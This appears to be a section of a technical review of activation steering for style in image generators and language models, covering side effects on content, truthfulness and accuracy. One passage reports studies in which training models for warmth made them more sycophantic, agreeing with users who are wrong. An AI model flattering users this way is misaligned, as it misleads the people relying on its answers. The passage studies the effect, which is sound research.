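Several tests on style itself have favoured straight paths. Li and colleagues interpolated between the style embeddings of two real pictures, and the generated images changed smoothly, without features suddenly appearing or disappearing. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) reports nearly linear transitions in portraits as the strength of a style increases. In text, *A Universal Vibe?* reports that formality fell as steering towards informality increased, with correlations of about −0.63 in English, Hebrew and Russian. These results show that style can be changed gradually, but the intermediate styles can still differ from those a person or prompt would produce.

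Results also depend on what researchers interpolate. *Staying True to the Origin* (2026) interpolates between learned parameters for different strengths of a style. Linear interpolation lost content when the style was just beginning to appear, while smooth curves did better. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) interpolates between Gram matrices, the texture statistics used by Gatys and colleagues, and gets patches of each texture side by side instead of one intermediate texture. Patches fit the interpolated statistics because a picture that is half brick and half grass has roughly the average of the two textures' Gram matrices. Interpolating between the paper's own learned parameters avoided the patches, though image quality was often slightly worse.

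A path can be nearly straight over short distances and still curve overall. On a circle, the straight line between two points 20 degrees apart misses the arc by at most about 4% of the line's length, compared with 50% for points on opposite sides. The U-Net bottleneck directions that scaled and combined well could therefore be short, nearly straight pieces of longer curves. Similarly, a straight line fits KANSteer's curves well over short stretches and less well over the full range. Butt and colleagues also conclude that linearity is a local approximation.

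### An experiment on graded styles

To settle whether the path between two styles is straight, researchers would need the same content at several strengths of one style. For images, the filters that Reimann and colleagues used could supply these without relying on words such as "slightly". For text, researchers could use OSE, a collection used in *DLM-SWAI* (2026) in which writers cover the same topic at different reading levels, but they would need to check that the simpler versions keep the same facts.

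1. Apply one style to 200 photographs at nine strengths. Have people confirm that the strengths look evenly ordered and that the subject stays the same.
2. Add the same noise to all nine versions of each photograph, run them through the generator, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Using half of the photographs and only the odd-numbered strengths, fit a straight line and a curve. Let the line place the strengths at unequal distances, because uneven steps do not make a path bend.
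4. Predict the even-numbered strengths for the other photographs. Compare the errors with the variation between repeated runs using different noise.
5. Steer new pictures to those held-out strengths along both paths. Have people who don't know which method produced each picture rate its style and check its subject.

The analysis should also fit a path to each photograph separately, because averaging straight paths can produce a bent one. Suppose a cat's activation moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in the first half of the range and then stays there. A house's activation stays at (0, 0) for the first half and then moves to (0, 2). Each path is straight, but their average goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The style would then need a different vector for each subject, not a curve.

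If the line predicts the held-out strengths as well as the curve does, the path is straight at that layer over the range tested. If the curve predicts them better but people see no difference in the steered pictures, the path bends, but the bend has little effect on the output. A curve is worth using for style only if it improves both the predictions and the pictures.

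## What else changes when style is changed

The tests of separability so far mostly checked whether a picture kept its subject or a text kept its topic. But a steered language model can stay on topic and still get its facts wrong, and a restyled picture can pick up objects from the painting that supplied the style. Such side effects have at least four possible causes. The style vector may be too strong, or the examples used to compute it may differ in content as well as style. Particular styles may usually occur with particular content in the training data. The network may also use the same parts to compute style and content.

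### Truthfulness in a literary style

In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards two literary styles and asked them questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They used Shakespeare's style for the original questions and the style of the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* for a Chinese translation. GPT-4o, instructed to ignore style, judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful.

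Without steering, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gave correct and helpful answers to 68% of the Chinese questions. Steering towards the novel's style with a difference in means lowered this to 29%. DRESS, an earlier method that steers within a style subspace, lowered it to 31%. Shen and colleagues' method, StyliTruth, reached 50%, so it avoided about half of the loss. The table gives the share of correct and helpful answers for all four models.

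| Model | Chinese novel, DRESS | Chinese novel, StyliTruth | Shakespeare, DRESS | Shakespeare, StyliTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 30.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 37.5% | 47.2% | 23.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.8% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.3% | 41.7% | 20.8% | 32.5% |

Nearly all of these scores are multiples of 1/72, so each test probably had only 72 questions. If so, Llama's gain in Chinese comes from a single answer.

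When asked which country has the most Nobel laureates, the model steered with DRESS answered Sweden, while the model steered with StyliTruth correctly answered the United States. But the StyliTruth model also said that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat, the kind of misconception the benchmark tests for. Some of the other methods' answers are garbled, so part of the measured loss comes from poor writing rather than false claims.

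### Accuracy and coherence

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects exam performance. They gave two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and steered them towards 14 tones and styles, such as humorous, concise and professional. Their tool, Auto Steer, turns a written request into changes to sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini scored style and coherence, each out of 5.

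| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no style requested | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no style requested | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

How much accuracy fell depended on the style. In the smaller model, accuracy stayed at about 61% with a concise or diplomatic style, but fell to 32% with a humorous one and 25% with an educational one, the score expected from guessing among four options. Some of these errors were answers marked wrong because they lacked the required answer tag. Prompting didn't reduce accuracy on average, but it also barely changed the style score, so the comparison doesn't show that a prompt with as strong an effect on style as steering would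 preserve accuracy.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods at many strengths on two Gemma-2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Some forms of activation steering made the target concept stronger in the output than prompting did, but all of these also had larger side effects. With non-English prompts, the intended effect often survived, but relevance and fluency suffered more. The 500 target concepts cover much more than style, so the trade-off for styles alone could be better or worse.

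### Steering too strongly

When the strength a is large, h + av points almost exactly along v, whatever h was. Language models rescale activations before using them in the next layer, so the later layers receive nearly the same input for every prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this limit for difference-in-means vectors, along with the trade-off between effect and distortion at lower strengths.

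Side effects often stay small up to some steering strength and then grow quickly. Diallo and colleagues' human ratings of comprehensibility followed this pattern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites a study in which a strength of 1 in either direction lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while much larger strengths made the text noticeably worse.

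*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) measures perplexity at different strengths of a related method, which changes the model's output scores instead of its activations. With the style of *Don Quixote*, the text's perplexity was 43 at zero strength, 21 at 0.1, over 1,500 at 0.8 and about 2,500 at 1. With the style of scientific papers, it exceeded 6,000 at 0.15. A safe strength for one style may therefore be far too high for another.

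Such curves can also mislead if researchers leave out failed answers. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) points out that steering towards longer reasoning can cause more failures and the failed answers can be unusually long.

One remedy is to adjust the strength for each token. StyliTruth shifts a token's activation a along each style direction v in proportion to (ā − a) · v, where ā is the average activation for text in the style, so a token that already matches the average along v is not shifted. When Shen and colleagues used a constant strength instead, the share of correct and helpful answers to the Chinese questions fell from 50% to 20%, and their combined score for style, meaning and fluency fell from 0.155 to 0.108.

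Adaptive steering strength can also reduce a model's other abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods for steering Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion or honesty. One method largely preserved the model's abilities when steering towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it also steered neutral tokens, which fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. Another method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score for both traits.

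Researchers can also stop steering after the first few tokens. In one example from *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), steering without a limit kept the intended terse, informal style to the end. When steering stopped after 20 tokens, the model returned to its normal reasoning, but its solution had an ordinary numbered layout and only traces of the intended style.

### Examples that also differ in content

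Researchers usually keep content out of a style vector by using matched examples, which Causal-Steer tries to do without. But matching is not enough to prevent side effects. Shen and colleagues used pairs of answers with the same meaning in two styles, and steering still made the models less truthful.

In image generation, users often supply a style as a single reference picture, which also has content. *CLeaR* (2026) describes a trade-off that can arise between suppressing this content and preserving the style. Le and colleagues found that existing methods with higher style scores also leaked more of the reference's content.

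*Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) uses better training pairs to address the problem. It first trains a style pathway on references whose content differs from that of the target picture, so copying objects doesn't help. It then freezes this pathway and learns corrections from the full reference, which can restore aspects of style that the first stage suppressed.

Feng, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CleanStyle*, filter the reference without retraining the generator. In the methods they studied, the generator reads the reference through keys and values in its cross-attention layers. Singular value decomposition splits each matrix of keys or values into components ranked by strength, σ. Feng and colleagues keep the strongest component and shrink the others:

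σ′ = σ e^(−ασ)

They chose this filter because using only the weaker components made leaked objects more prominent, while the strongest component alone weakened the style. This is likely because style affects the whole picture, while objects differ from place to place. If so, the filter would work less well on a reference image filled by one subject, such as a wheat field. The value of α starts high while the layout forms, then falls. Without this schedule, the pictures lost stylistic texture.

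Feng and colleagues also changed the generator's *guidance*, which normally exaggerates the difference between the noise predicted at each step with the reference and with a blank input. They replaced the blank input with the weaker components, which pushes the picture away from the content those components carry. The table shows both changes applied to InstantStyle and includes the earlier method IP-Adapter for comparison.

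| Version | Match to prompt | Style similarity, CLIP | Style similarity, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantStyle | 0.228 | 0.718 | 0.396 |
| InstantStyle with the filter | 0.244 | 0.671 | 0.390 |
| InstantStyle with the filter and new guidance | 0.231 | 0.711 | 0.386 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.135 | 0.885 | 0.675 |

The filter improved the match to the prompt but lowered style similarity. Part of that drop may be harmless, because CLIP and DINO similarity scores also depend on content. IP-Adapter had the highest style similarity but the worst match to the prompt, as expected, because it copies much of the reference. In a user study with 43 participants and seven methods, InstantStyle with both changes won 56.5% of the votes for style similarity, compared with 12.8% for the original, even though its automatic style scores were slightly lower.

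*SafeStyle* (2026) estimates a style subspace and a content subspace, but keeps the useful part of their overlap and limits the size of the vector it adds. On a test where the references and prompts had unrelated content, it reports 0.8% leakage and a DINO style similarity of 0.474.

### Styles that usually come with certain content

Even carefully matched examples can't fully separate properties that usually occur together. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users who are wrong. The training examples were existing answers rewritten to be warmer. The rewriting instructions required every factual detail to stay the same, but also asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. Reassurance and validation go beyond tone, and people who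 offer reassurance often agree as well.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy itself causes these declines. It compares prompts with different amounts of warmth and proposes instructions that treat warmth as "a style choice, not a truth modifier". This study prompted models and the other study fine-tuned them, so neither steered activations.

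*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds the same association in the examples used to build steering vectors. It plots the examples' activations along a warmth vector and a sycophancy vector. Even after the two vectors were made orthogonal, hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic, so the data give little evidence of what that combination looks like. The paper suggests that more careful datasets would help.

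This could also explain some of the errors in StyliTruth's experiments. Few texts discuss computer viruses in Shakespeare's English, so steering a model towards that style may introduce old ideas as well as old words. Steering towards a modern style on the same questions would help test this.

### Attention heads that serve both style and truth

To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues trained two probes on each attention head, one to distinguish styled answers from ordinary ones and the other to distinguish true answers from false ones. In the heads that ranked among the best on both tests, the difference-in-means vectors for style and truth overlapped more than in other heads (p = 0.01).

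StyliTruth steers the selected heads as follows.

1. Subtract each ordinary answer's activation from that of its styled version, and find the K main directions of these differences. These form the columns of V.
2. Compute the differences between true and false answers in the same way. In heads that serve both style and truth, remove the style part of each difference t, which leaves t′ = t − V Vᵀ t. Then find the K main directions of what remains.
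3. While the model writes, push the activations along both the style directions and the truth directions.

The projection changes only the truth directions, so adding the style vector can still reduce the truth component by the same amount. For example, let the truth vector be (1, 0) and the style vector be (−0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of the style vector lowers the truth component by 0.6. Adding 0.6 units of the truth vector restores it, but reduces the style component from 1 to 0.64. Removing the style component from the truth vector and rescaling the result to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). Adding 0.75 units of this new vector instead also restores the truth component, but leaves the style component at 1.

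StyliTruth therefore compensates for the damage more than it prevents it, and the results are consistent with this. On the Chinese questions, steering for style alone gave 33% correct and helpful answers. Adding truth directions gave 32% without the projection and 50% with it. Steering for truth in a separate second pass gave 35% and removed most of the style.

Shen and colleagues estimate that the projection discards about K/d of the truth information, where d is the length of the activation, and call this loss negligible. But each attention head in Qwen1.5-14B outputs 128 numbers, and the best K was 64, so their formula gives a loss of about half. The estimate also assumes that the style and truth directions are unrelated, but they measured an overlap between them in these heads.

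### Copying by position

A generator can draw a giraffe in the style of a carved wooden bull by using *shared attention*, which lets patches of the giraffe picture take in information from patches of the bull picture. This transfers style fairly well in U-Nets, but in FLUX it tends to reproduce the bull itself. *Untwisting RoPE* (Mikaeili, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) traced the copying to FLUX's *rotary positional encoding* (RoPE), which encodes each patch's position.

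1. Shared attention matches each giraffe patch's query q against the keys k of the bull's patches as well as those of its own picture.
2. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. It rotates each pair by an angle equal to the patch's position times a frequency θ. The frequencies range from 1 down to about 1/10,000.
3. Each pair then contributes |q| |k| cos(φ + Δθ) to the match, where φ is the angle between the query and key pairs before rotation and Δ is the distance between the patches.
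4. If two patches have identical pairs, φ is 0. At a distance of 3, the cosine is −0.99 for θ = 1 but still above 0.999 for θ = 0.01. High-frequency pairs therefore favour patches at the same position, while low-frequency pairs favour similar content anywhere.
5. In ordinary generation, favouring nearby patches keeps details coherent. In shared attention, the reference also has a patch at the same position, so each giraffe patch keeps taking in information from the corresponding bull patch until the bull reappears.

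Suppose a giraffe patch has one high-frequency pair (θ = 1) and one low-frequency pair (θ = 0.01), and each pair can contribute up to 4 to the attention score. A reference patch at the same position with only moderately similar content (cosine 0.5) scores 2 + 2 = 4. A reference patch with identical content 3 positions away scores −3.96 + 4.00 = 0.04, so the patch at the same position gets most of the attention. If the high-frequency part of the reference keys shrinks to a tenth, the scores become 2.2 and 3.6, and the patch with identical content gets more attention.

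Mikaeili and colleagues' remedy multiplies each pair in the reference keys by

s = s_high + (s_low − s_high) r²

where r runs from 0 for the highest frequency to 1 for the lowest. The value s_high is below 1 and s_low is above 1. Both rise during denoising, so fine texture can transfer once the layout is in place.

Simpler ways to prevent copying from the reference image failed. Limiting shared attention to later denoising steps, when style mostly forms, did not stop the copying. Turning RoPE off for the reference badly distorted the pictures. AlignedGen, another method, shifts the reference to different positions, but the generator can then treat it as a continuation of the new picture. In one example, the Tower of Pisa appeared in a beach scene.

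In a user study, 25 participants ranked the best three of five results for each of 20 examples, and each first place earned 3 points. Mikaeili and colleagues' method averaged 2.40 points, compared with 1.26 for AlignedGen and 1.15 for B-LoRA. Participants judged style, leakage and structure together, and some methods used different generators, so the scores do not measure leakage alone.

### Why right angles are not enough

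If the vectors for two properties overlap, removing the overlap seems an obvious remedy. But vectors at right angles at one layer can still have overlapping effects on the output, because later layers combine the numbers again. In the toy model, with subject x and style y, let a later layer compute the subject as

x + max(0, x + y − 3)

The result for the cat photo (1, 0) is 1, and it stays 1 after adding the watercolour vector (0, 2), which gives (1, 2). The result for the house photo (4, 0) is 5, but adding the same vector gives (4, 2) and raises the result to 7. The vector changes the house's subject even though it has no subject component. Adding (−1, 2) instead keeps the house at 5 but lowers the cat from 1 to 0. No single vector that adds 2 to the style number preserves both subjects.

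*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a similar problem in real language models. Steering towards one trained behaviour also induced another, even after the second behaviour's direction was removed from the steering vector at every layer. The new vector induced the unwanted behaviour at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in three cases. Conversely, vectors that overlap can have fairly separate effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness had a much smaller effect on carelessness. The orthogonality in Timilsina and colleagues' theorem is different because it concerns changes in the finished image, after all the layers have acted.

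Projection can also remove part of the intended effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making five personality vectors fully orthogonal reduced their overlap but substantially weakened steering, so it separates only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Choosing a different layer changes how vectors interfere but doesn't reliably prevent the interference. In *ORBIT* (2026), the same two tone vectors could point in similar directions at one layer and in opposing directions at another.

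A more promising remedy is to learn each new vector while the earlier ones are already steering the model, so that the new vector accounts for how they change the activations. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that, at any given perplexity, this method expressed the traits more strongly than adding separately learned vectors did.

Many vectors can also produce nearly the same style. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random vectors at right angles to those for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the steering effect hardly changed. Researchers could therefore compare several vectors that work equally well for a style and choose the one that least harms truthfulness and accuracy.
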